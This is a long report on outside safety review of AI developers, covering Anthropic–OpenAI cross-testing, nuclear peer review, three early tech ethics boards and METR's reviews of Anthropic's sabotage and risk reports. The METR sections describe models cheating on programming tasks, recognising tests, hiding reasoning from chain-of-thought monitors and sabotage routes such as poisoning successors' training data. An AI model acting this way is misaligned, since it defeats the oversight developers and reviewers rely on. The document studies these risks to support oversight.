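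OpenAI (2025) published the other half. Claude followed its operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them, and both Claude models scored perfectly on one test of keeping a password secret. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, though OpenAI's automatic grader accounted for part of the difference. On questions designed to provoke false answers, Claude refused as much as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less and made more things up. On tests for scheming, or covertly working against instructions, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

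These comparisons are rough because each company built its tests around its own models. GPT-4o and o3 made mistakes with software tools in about 6% of Anthropic's conversations, almost certainly because Anthropic's setup was unfamiliar to them. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed conversations that people had designed to defeat OpenAI's models, so the test may have been easier for Claude. Nuclear reviewers also bring habits from their own plants, but they have a common written standard to correct for those habits.

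The companies learned from the reviews, but it's harder to find a decision that changed. Bowman and colleagues write that their work helped them improve their own tests, and OpenAI valued scenarios it hadn't thought to include, such as ones about whistleblowing. OpenAI also found that most of the criticism matched its existing priorities. It had already released GPT-5, which it described as substantially better on sycophancy and misuse, by the time the findings appeared.

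Neither company tested the other's unreleased models, and Anthropic couldn't use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning. The exercise also did not cover how the companies train their models, protect them or decide to release them. By contrast, *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), calls for peers to visit a new plant one to two months before anyone loads the first fuel. The equivalent in AI would be a visit before a developer starts using a new model widely within the company.

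### Whether they have done it again

There is no sign that the companies have published a second round. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement to test each other's models. According to the terms relayed in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), the agreement would have been legally binding, covered only commercially available models, and stopped either company from keeping the other's data.

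Accounts of what happened next conflict. Rai's article and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describe talks in progress. Two days after Rai's article, Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026), published on an investment site, reported that the deal had fallen through after reaching the contract stage. The week before, OpenAI's policy chief had said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but that work may not have included testing each other's models. In mid-November, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much of the testing still happened inside the companies that build the models.

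Even at the time of the first exercise, Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination of this kind to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because it takes a lot of organising and skill with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials might scale better. This is probably true for models already on sale, because an outside group with the same tests could repeat most of the exercise without either company's permission, though it would have to work with the usual filters in place.

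### Why INPO has more leverage

AI companies share some of the utilities' fear of one another's accidents, because a disaster at one company could bring harsh regulation down on all of them. But they can also gain customers from a rival's trouble, which the utilities mostly could not. When Peach Bottom closed, its owner's customers could not simply switch to another nuclear utility, whereas many of OpenAI's customers could move to Anthropic in an afternoon. Competitors can still cooperate on safety, as American utilities have shown by continuing to share safety information even where they now compete.

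The utilities also share the cost of accidents. Federal law requires every reactor owner to contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds the responsible plant's own liability insurance, and NEIL spreads the cost of damage to the plants themselves. AI companies have no comparable pool. If they created one, its insurer would have a reason to demand confidential reviews and raise premiums after a bad one. However, the insurer would struggle to set those premiums because AI has no long record of accidents. Peach Bottom also shows that an insurer with access to the reports may not act on them.

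The largest difference is that nuclear operators answer to a regulator. A utility could ignore INPO's reviewers for years, but the NRC could shut down its plant, and one that quarrelled with INPO knew government inspectors might be next. No American agency licenses AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors. If OpenAI had dismissed everything Anthropic found in 2025, the published report might have embarrassed it, but there would have been no other automatic consequence.

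INPO is also a permanent organisation with its own staff, so it can follow up on its reviews. The 2025 exercise had no overall rating, no commitments to fix problems and no follow-up review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since backed an industry-wide safety standards body, according to Mint. Such a body could send mixed teams to several companies, so that no company would have to review its own reviewer. Two companies that test only each other have an incentive to be lenient, because each will soon be tested by the other.

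### Collusion and trade secrets

Rivals who review each other could collude in other ways. They might agree on tests that all their models pass, or keep quiet about a weakness they share. They might also use safety meetings to coordinate prices or release dates. Even an honest agreement to delay a dangerous model could raise questions under competition law, because to outsiders it may look much like an agreement to hold back supply.

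Trade secrets, however, encourage reviews too shallow to find much. A visiting engineer at a nuclear plant sees methods that the industry already shares, but an Anthropic researcher inside OpenAI might see how it trains its next model, and would still know it afterwards, even if bound to confidentiality. To prevent this, the terms reported in 2026 kept the testers outside the company they were testing.

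INPO's rule against commercial use helps only where members trust each other to obey it. Its system for accrediting training programmes has a stronger safeguard. INPO's staff and people from the industry visit the plants, but a separate board decides whether to grant, suspend or withdraw accreditation. In 2007 no more than two of the five members sitting on a case could come from utilities, and the others came from universities, training in other industries and a list nominated by the NRC. A similar system for AI could let competitors' engineers help design the tests and explain the results, while people with no stake in any developer handled the confidential material and made the judgement.

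## Three early review boards, at DeepMind Health, Axon and Stanford

An American utility that ignored INPO still had to answer to a regulator that could close its plant. Few technology companies faced a regulator with comparable power in the late 2010s, when some of them began to appoint their own review panels. The health division of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, gave its panel a budget and the freedom to publish. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that could only advise, and in 2022 most of its members resigned in protest. In 2020, Stanford University began requiring some researchers to go through review by a faculty panel before they could collect their grants.

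### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind started working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, in July 2015 to develop Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses when blood tests suggest damage to a patient's kidneys. The app contained no AI at that stage and displayed warnings from a standard National Health Service formula. To test the app, the Royal Free sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients. New Scientist criticised the arrangement in April 2016, other outlets followed, and many people worried that Google was getting their medical files.

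DeepMind had expected suspicion of this kind, and in 2016 it appointed nine outsiders to watch over its health work. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman chose the members, according to the panel's first annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). He wanted experts with a reputation for integrity who would be willing "to yell at us". The members elected their own chair, the former MP Julian Huppert. To mark their independence, they took no pay. They signed a short pledge instead of a nondisclosure agreement. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and for outside experts, whom they could hire without asking DeepMind. The panel spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to raise the budget.

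The panel's only obligation was to publish a report every year. Huppert recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies* that DeepMind had no control over the report's contents, and that the reviewers could look at anything except confidential patient data. They could also go to the press whenever they liked. METR had much less freedom when it reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol a decade later.

### What the reviewers found

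The members could not judge the security of the software, so they used part of the budget to hire a security firm, First Base Technologies. Its analysts spent two weeks examining the app, the servers, the way DeepMind wrote its code, and the data centre, which they visited. They found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one moderate, and the panel published their reports. When Huppert later asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow the same thing, it told him there was no need because it knew its software was secure.

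Other hired experts looked at how clinicians would use the app. One firm noticed that the screens did not respond to people wearing surgical gloves. It also wanted DeepMind to rework the button clinicians used to say whether they would see a patient. DeepMind later replaced the ambiguous yes-or-no answer with clearer options. The reviewers themselves thought DeepMind was doing too little to explain its relationship with Google to the public.

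The panel said its most important question concerned the 1.6 million records. It commissioned a legal opinion from an outside law firm. Under British data law, the opinion depended on whether DeepMind was a "data controller", which decides what to do with personal data and bears most of the legal responsibility, or a "data processor", which only follows the controller's instructions. The lawyer concluded that DeepMind had been a processor, and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts or breached patients' confidence. Any legal failing in the testing was therefore a matter for the Royal Free. The panel had no role in reviewing the hospital, so it declined to comment further, although it criticised the original agreement as unclear.

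Days before the report came out, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data law in Britain, announced in *Royal Free* (2017) that the hospital had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The ICO reached this conclusion because patients had not been told enough and would not reasonably have expected their records to be used this way. It could impose fines of up to £500,000 but instead asked the hospital to sign a list of commitments. The hospital had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effect on privacy, and pay for an independent audit that the ICO could publish.

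These two verdicts are compatible, as the panel pointed out, because the ICO also treated DeepMind as a processor. But critics thought the reviewers had been too lenient. The campaign group medConfidential argued that DeepMind hadn't used any of the existing ways to test such software without exposing confidential records. The ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) weakens that argument somewhat, because in it the ICO accepted the hospital's case that clinical testing had required large volumes of data to keep patients safe. Still, a processor can behave badly while following its instructions, and a panel set up to hold DeepMind to more than the legal minimum could have said more about whether the company should have accepted the records on those terms.

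Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind applied AI to health data, despite their special access to the company's systems and staff. They were volunteers with other jobs, and the panel admitted that some could not give the work as much time as it needed. In the first section's model, the reviewers had plenty of access, but a shortage of capacity kept *d* down.

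The largest changes are also hard to credit to the panel. DeepMind and the Royal Free replaced their contract in November 2016, after critical press coverage and months before the panel's first report. On the day of the ICO's ruling, DeepMind (2017) admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and people's fears about a large technology company. The reviewers may have pushed for both in private, but the public record suggests that the press coverage prompted the new contract and the ruling prompted the admission.

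### The warning about Google

In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) checked how DeepMind had responded to the first. The reviewers were satisfied with its response on security. They found the most change in its work with patients and the public, which included a new user group of patients and carers and a programme of events. But DeepMind still had not properly explained its relationship with Google, a gap the panel called as conspicuous as it had been a year earlier.

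The reviewers also wrote 12 principles for companies that handle health data, and DeepMind agreed to be judged by them. The principles went beyond the law and covered matters such as excessive profit and locking hospitals into one supplier. The panel didn't think DeepMind planned to sell data or use it for advertising. It was more worried that Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, might one day order the health division to break its promises, or that a new chief executive might drop them. It therefore recommended finding ways to make public commitments last through a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. Suleyman had given the panel assurances about independence, but Huppert said in BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) that the company needed to put them in a binding, public form in case Suleyman left.

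The panel's terms had meanwhile become a little more conventional. DeepMind now paid members £6,157 a year, because unpaid work was hard for anyone without a generous employer. Members agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. These changes don't seem to have softened the second report, though the company's veto over appointments might have affected the panel if it had lasted longer.

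DeepMind (2018) responded that it was still developing its longer-term business model. Five months later, on 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (2018) that the team behind Streams would join Google. The panel ended with the move, shortly after appointing three new members. DeepMind called the panel too focused on Britain and "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. Medical Device Network reported that Google had announced no plans to set up a similar panel or to publish its hospital contracts as DeepMind had done.

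Hassabis and colleagues said they wanted Google's help in bringing Streams to many more hospitals, which is an ordinary reason for a reorganisation, and nothing in the record shows that Google made the move to get rid of the reviewers. But the reviewers had warned that the owner could undo the division's voluntary commitments, which included the panel itself. The ICO's demands outlasted the panel. In July 2019 the ICO confirmed that the Royal Free had done everything it had promised, and told the hospitals using Streams to have the right legal documents in place before the app moved to Google.

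Huppert thinks the panel improved DeepMind Health in several ways but did not last long enough, or become well enough known, to show the public that the company deserved trust. Journalists sometimes took mild criticism as a hint of something much worse, because they were used to reports that companies had cleaned up first. He also saw a drawback in the reviewers having no duty of confidentiality. They had a right to know what happened inside DeepMind Health, but nobody could tell them about matters at Alphabet, its owner, that required a nondisclosure agreement. Their freedom to speak (a high *r*) therefore limited what they could learn about Alphabet. A reviewer could avoid part of this problem by agreeing to keep specified facts confidential while retaining the right to publish conclusions.

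### Axon's ethics board

Axon set up its AI ethics board in April 2018. By 2019 it had 11 members with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, policing, civil liberties and public policy, according to Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras*. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, ran the meetings and published the board's reports, and the centre's founder, Barry Friedman, sat on the board. The board could only advise, and Axon sometimes rejected its advice.

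Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, published in June 2019, addressed whether police body cameras should identify people by matching their faces to a database. After a year of meetings and research, the board concluded that the technology was too unreliable, and was particularly concerned that it performed worse for some races and genders than others. According to the report, the board asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products, and Axon agreed.

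This was a success, since Axon was the country's largest maker of body cameras and other companies might have followed it into the market. But Axon gave up fairly little. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* reported that its chief executive, Rick Smith, cited the technology's limitations on body cameras as well as the ethical concerns. He promised only that Axon would not sell such products "at this time". The board had also left open whether better technology could ever be acceptable. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that matched faces against a watch list.

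### The Taser drones

In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a much more contentious product, a drone that could fire a Taser. At that point Axon was proposing a pilot study with police, limited to particular situations. The board voted 8–4 against it, according to the members' later statement, quoted by AI News.

A few weeks later, a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Just over a week after the shooting, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The plan went far beyond the pilot that the board had rejected. Axon would place the drones in schools and other likely targets, and surround those places with cameras streaming live video. If the Taser failed to stop an attacker, the drone could ram him, as Fortune (2022) reported.

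The board knew about the announcement beforehand and pleaded with Axon not to proceed. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman said he had begged Smith to consult the board before going public, as its operating principles required. Smith went ahead. When members accused the company of exploiting the shootings, he told the Associated Press that the drone might save lives and that the public ought to discuss it.

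On Monday 6 June, nine of the 12 members resigned. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they said they had joined believing they could influence the company, and that for a time they had. They wrote that they had accepted being advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that they could not bear the company rushing ahead with this plan. Only eight members had opposed the pilot, so at least one who resigned must have been willing to let Axon test a Taser drone under narrow conditions.

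MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported the resignations and the end of the plan together. Days earlier, Smith had said he was pressing ahead. Axon now said that it had meant the announcement to start a conversation and that it had paused development, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). The resignations very likely contributed to this decision, but Axon received so much criticism in those few days that nobody outside the company can say how much they mattered.

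Axon remained interested in drones after the pause. By September 2023, The Markup was reporting that Axon had bought a maker of military drones. The purchase gave Axon more of what it would need to build armed drones for schools, though owning such a company is very different from deploying them there. The nine people who had objected most strongly in 2022 no longer had inside knowledge of Axon's plans.

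### Stanford's hold on grant money

Stanford started its Ethics and Society Review because university ethics boards check whether a study might harm its participants but usually don't consider how its results might affect everyone else. A project that trains a surveillance system on public data could pass such a board without anyone asking who would use the system.

The new review adds a step between winning a grant and receiving it. A funding programme first chooses projects on their merits. The researchers then write a statement of the risks their work poses to society, to particular groups and to people in other countries, and explain what they will do about each. A panel of Stanford faculty from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. The programme releases the money only when the researchers complete the review.

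In *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues studied the first year of the review system they had designed. The panel worked with a Stanford programme that funds AI research and considered 41 proposals. It accepted most of them after the first statement, sent the others back for further work, and eventually supported them all. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the planning, possible misuse of the results, and data that didn't represent the population. Researchers had to address such concerns with specific commitments in their plans.

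In a survey, 58% of the researchers who replied said the review had influenced their project's design, and every respondent was willing to go through it again. The sample was small, so the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%, and the second could be as low as 87%. Respondents also had some reason to be polite, because their next grant could depend on the same review. More importantly, the survey measured only what researchers thought had changed. The study had no comparison group of similar projects without a review, and a single year was too short to show whether researchers kept their commitments or whether anyone was safer as a result.

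Stanford has since extended the review to other grant programmes, so administrators evidently find it workable. Its main advantage is that it happens before researchers have hired staff or collected data, when safeguards are easy to add. Researchers also have a strong incentive to add them quickly, because the grant money is waiting. The panel can get an answer without publicity, so the discussion can stay private and reasonably friendly.

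### When the advice was expensive

All three review boards secured changes that required little sacrifice. DeepMind fixed its software, spent more time with patients and published its contracts. Axon gave up a product it thought wasn't ready. Stanford researchers revised their plans and kept their grants.

The results were worse when reviewers asked a project's leaders to give up something they badly wanted to keep. The DeepMind panel wanted promises that would bind Alphabet, and Alphabet absorbed the division instead. Axon's board opposed a drone that the chief executive personally championed, and he overrode it. We can't learn much about this kind of conflict from Stanford's first year, because no researcher lost a grant over the panel's objections. A professor who has to drop a project's central idea might fight much harder than one who has to find better data. The faculty panel would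 then have to refuse money to a colleague the funders had already chosen.

The Axon case is the best evidence that resignation can work as leverage, but it helped that nine people left together, had a reputation from the face-recognition decision, and published their reasons while the story was already in the news. One member leaving quietly six months later would probably have achieved nothing. Even in these good conditions, the prospect of a walkout did not stop Smith from making the announcement. The resignations also used up the board's influence, since the members who left could not object to the next product. Members may therefore accept several smaller defeats to save the threat for something worse, and a company that understands this can go ahead with many things they oppose.

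The leverage from withholding money doesn't run out in the same way, because each new project needs a new grant. But Stanford's system depends on a funder who is separate from the researchers and willing to wait. A company that pays for projects from its own revenue has no such funder, and one with eager investors may get the money elsewhere. Outside Stanford, the nearest equivalents would be a government agency or a large customer that holds back payment until reviewers have finished.

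Publishing had a more gradual effect at DeepMind Health, and the panel could do it repeatedly, but only while the company kept the panel going. A company that creates its own reviewers can usually abolish them, and a merger, a new product line or a change of chief executive can be enough to make it do so without any bad motive. A committee of the company's directors may have formal power to stop a release, but it too can be vulnerable to whoever appoints the directors.

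DeepMind's hospital customers could have given the review panel some protection. Their contracts with the company limited how it could use their data, and did not depend on one executive's goodwill. If the contracts had also required an independent panel with a fixed budget, Google would have needed the hospitals' agreement to drop it.

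## Safety frameworks and outside reviews of written risk reports

DeepMind Health's review panel lasted only until the company reorganised. AI developers have since written outside review into their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which risks they test for and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Review is more secure when it is written into a framework than when it depends on one executive's enthusiasm, but a developer can still change its own framework.

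### What the frameworks promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies most heavily on written argument. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report is supposed to explain how dangerous Anthropic's models are, what evidence and safeguards the company relies on, and how its past decisions look in hindsight. Anthropic also says it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public reviews of these reports from outsiders, but this wording, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sets no deadline. thezvi calls the policy a plan of action, since Anthropic can change it at any time and readers mostly have to trust the company's judgement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, may request an outside review of the August 2026 report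 but had not done so when thezvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they will use outsiders mainly to test models. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company works with outside testers if it decides a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable testers are available. It may also ask independent experts for an opinion on its evidence. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says the company may use outside evaluators when it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a dangerous threshold. Each developer decides whether to ask for outside help, whom to ask and what to show them. Neither framework gives reviewers a right to publish or obliges the developer to answer them.

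These clauses are loose enough that a developer's practice matters more than their wording. Anthropic has the longest record of outside review. METR reviewed all or part of its risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026.

### The pilot

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind before it had to. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as practice for obligations that the company's policy might later impose. It argues that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which were already on sale, posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help to cause a later catastrophe. The report examines nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or leaving a back door in a company's code. It also argues more generally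 that Opus 4 was unreliable on long and complex tasks, couldn't hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and finished in late October. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including passages it planned to remove from the public version. Anthropic also shared a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, samples of data from earlier tests, and its internal evidence for concluding that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR was free to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

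METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm in writing. If they were false, the report's argument would be badly weakened. The assumptions included that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability, that nobody had seen it do badly on tests on purpose, and that training had not punished it for reasoning openly about deception.

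The question about punishment led to the review's most useful discovery. Developers read a model's chain of thought partly to see whether it is planning something harmful. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out of the text and misbehave anyway. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such penalising had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have discovered this from the draft, because its writers apparently didn't know it.

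To check Anthropic's other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It mainly disagreed with the claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide bad intentions. Anthropic assumed that a model would have to work out a deception in writing, where monitors could see it. METR thought that training might instead make misbehaviour something like an instinct, so the model wouldn't need to write out its reasoning. It considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, so the objection reduced its confidence only slightly.

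The report improved between drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor, some of them new. METR also checked the redactions and found them small, clearly marked and reasonable. Anthropic followed METR's suggestion to tell readers more about what it had removed about the growth in computing power between models.

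METR mostly recommended gathering better evidence. It wanted Anthropic to record incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers, test its monitoring systems against known bad behaviour, and find ways to show what more capable models cannot do. It also suggested removing discussions of scheming from the training data, so that a model would have to invent its own strategies.

### Claude Opus 4.6

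For its next review, METR received Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, sent back comments two weeks later, and got a revised report on 3 March. It then published a review of each version. METR tells readers to rely on the first review, which covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. This is better than the pilot's arrangement, where readers can see how many problems METR found in the early draft but not what most of them were.

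This time METR saw the full report, including its five redacted passages, a draft of the internal critique, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it calls several of the supporting claims weak.

One weak point was Anthropic's confidence in its tests for misalignment, or dangerous goals. Software had generated many of the test situations, and METR expected that models could recognise them as artificial. A model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its tests, but METR described its own view of that claim as "uncertain". METR had also caught the model cheating in more than 10% of runs on a set of long programming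 tasks, probably over twice the previous model's rate, though METR warns that the comparison wasn't rigorous. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but Anthropic's tests had missed some bad behaviour and might have missed worse.

METR also thought Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could be turned into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. But METR found in Anthropic's published documentation that five of the 16 had first answered differently. Three had said it was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after somebody followed up. They may have misread the question, but METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

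METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Taking this into account was sensible, but it means the written case was weaker than the verdict suggests. A reviewer judging the same report before release would not have had that evidence.

Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. Both significant issues were about how Anthropic had framed its argument. METR had objected that the report treated one stage of training as almost the only likely source of dangerous goals and never made clear what abilities a saboteur would need. Six significant issues remained. Anthropic could have resolved one by adding a sentence on whether any other big AI developer used Claude on a large scale. Most of the rest required new experiments or deeper analysis, which Anthropic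 was unlikely to complete in the six days between METR's draft and the revised report.

METR's recommendations were more specific than in the pilot. Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, and METR wanted it to monitor closer to 100%. METR also wanted harder tests of dangerous abilities in place of the staff survey, and it wanted people to attack the company's monitoring and review systems. It suggested training a model to hide its reasoning, to find out how well it could, and setting aside some tests that nobody at Anthropic would use to guide training. METR published its own attack on the monitoring later in March, but it had probably begun that work before Anthropic could respond to the review.

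### A conclusion without enough support

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that section of the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but said the report did not adequately support it.

The argument again relied on a survey of employees. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one person who skipped a question as having answered no. A more basic objection was that the report's test was whether a model could take over research completely, when AI could speed research up a great deal before that point and the speed alone might be dangerous.

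METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. METR asked Anthropic to use larger and better-designed surveys and to report other measurements that would give earlier warning.

As in March, METR wrote one review of the original text and another that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. The second, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still says that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

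### A lighter review in October

Anthropic's next report appeared in August 2026 and covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model used inside the company. The report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese trade site ITmedia. Despite the higher rating, the review of the misalignment section was shallower than before.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight", and they based it solely on the internal version of the report. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced its plans for independent evaluators with much more access, and the reviewers expected better terms in future. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sums up METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the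 risk was low.

Anthropic could still veto publication, as it could in March. METR had said then that it wanted the company to be able only to redact confidential details. In October, Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback did not change the reviewers' conclusions. In November, METR came closer to the terms it wanted when it published a review of the August report's section on automated research. Anthropic could redact non-public information from that review, but METR had the right to say when Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted information.

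In that November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR based the review on a much deeper investigation of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

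### What a reviewer can check on paper

Reviewers can most easily check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. In the pilot, Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that the two are almost unrelated, since a capable model can also be easy to trick. An expert can make this kind of objection without special access, and anyone with the public report could have made this one.

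A reviewer can also compare a summary with its source, which is how METR caught the problems with both surveys. If the developer shares a private version of the report, the reviewer can compare it with the public one. METR concluded that the public August report understated how much Anthropic's work was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version called a higher figure plausible, which readers of the public version could not have known.

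The underlying facts are much harder to check. In the pilot, Anthropic explained how it had estimated the growth in computing power between its models, but METR could not directly verify the figures. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic volunteered that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at sabotage than the report implied. This made METR slightly less worried about sabotage but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed mistakes. A less candid developer could have withheld this information.

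Omissions are even harder to catch, because a reviewer can't object to evidence it has never heard of. A company that leaves an awkward fact out of a report can claim that it didn't seem relevant. The assurance checklist removes that excuse by having the company confirm in writing that no such fact exists, so it must either disclose the fact or lie. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could expose it. METR separately asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report, and Anthropic said it had received no relevant reports.

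These protections work best against carelessness. A company that wanted to deceive METR could give technically true answers, keep the few informed employees quiet, or find a more agreeable reviewer next time. METR said its early practice would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. The reviews test whether Anthropic's staff have reasoned well, and rely on those staff being broadly honest. That may be enough while nearly everyone involved believes the risk is low, but assuming honesty is much riskier when a truthful report could prevent a release.

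Reviewers with deeper access have to take less on trust. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said its company-wide risk assessment earlier that year had let it set an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that previous projects had needed. METR also thought periodic assessments of a whole company were more promising than reviews of one model at release, at least for misalignment. Anthropic's risk reports are moving in this direction, since they come out on a schedule and the August report included an unreleased model.

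### How much of the advice developers take

One way to measure a reviewer's leverage is to count how many of its recommendations the developer follows. OpenAI made this count unusually easy when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and modify, in August 2025. A bad actor might retrain such a model for harmful work, so before the release OpenAI tried to train versions that were as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods before the models came out.

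OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, which describes the models and their safety tests, reports that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI acted on nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent, and on two of the other 10. Among other changes, it ran a new test of whether the models could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it explained more clearly which attackers it had in mind.

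OpenAI also gave reasons for declining urgent advice. The reviewers wanted it to discard an existing biology test because perhaps a third of the questions contained errors. OpenAI agreed that the concern was valid but kept the test, because it had few alternatives and wanted results it could compare with those for its other models. The reviewers also recommended giving the models many attempts at each task, across all the tests, and keeping the best attempt. OpenAI did this on some tasks and expected little benefit from doing more, so it arguably adopted that recommendation in part.

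In October 2025, METR published its own account of its recommendations and how OpenAI followed up on them. When both sides publish, outsiders can judge whether the developer's refusal of a recommendation was reasonable, and the developer has to give an explanation that will hold up when the reviewer reads it. Publishing takes the developer very little effort and could easily become a standard part of reviews.

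These counts are an imperfect measure of reviewers' influence, because a recommendation to clarify a paragraph counts the same as one to rebuild a monitoring system. Reviewers who want a good record can ask for easy changes, and developers can take credit for changes they had already planned. The gpt-oss count also combines three reviewers, so it doesn't measure METR's influence alone.

At Anthropic, following the same advice from one report to the next is more informative. In October 2025 METR recommended better ways to establish what models could not do. The following March it complained that the report on Opus 4.6 had very little evidence of what the model could not do, and in May it found another argument that rested on a staff survey. Anthropic had finished the report METR criticised in May before the March review came out, so it hadn't ignored the March criticism, but it had had the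 October recommendation for months.

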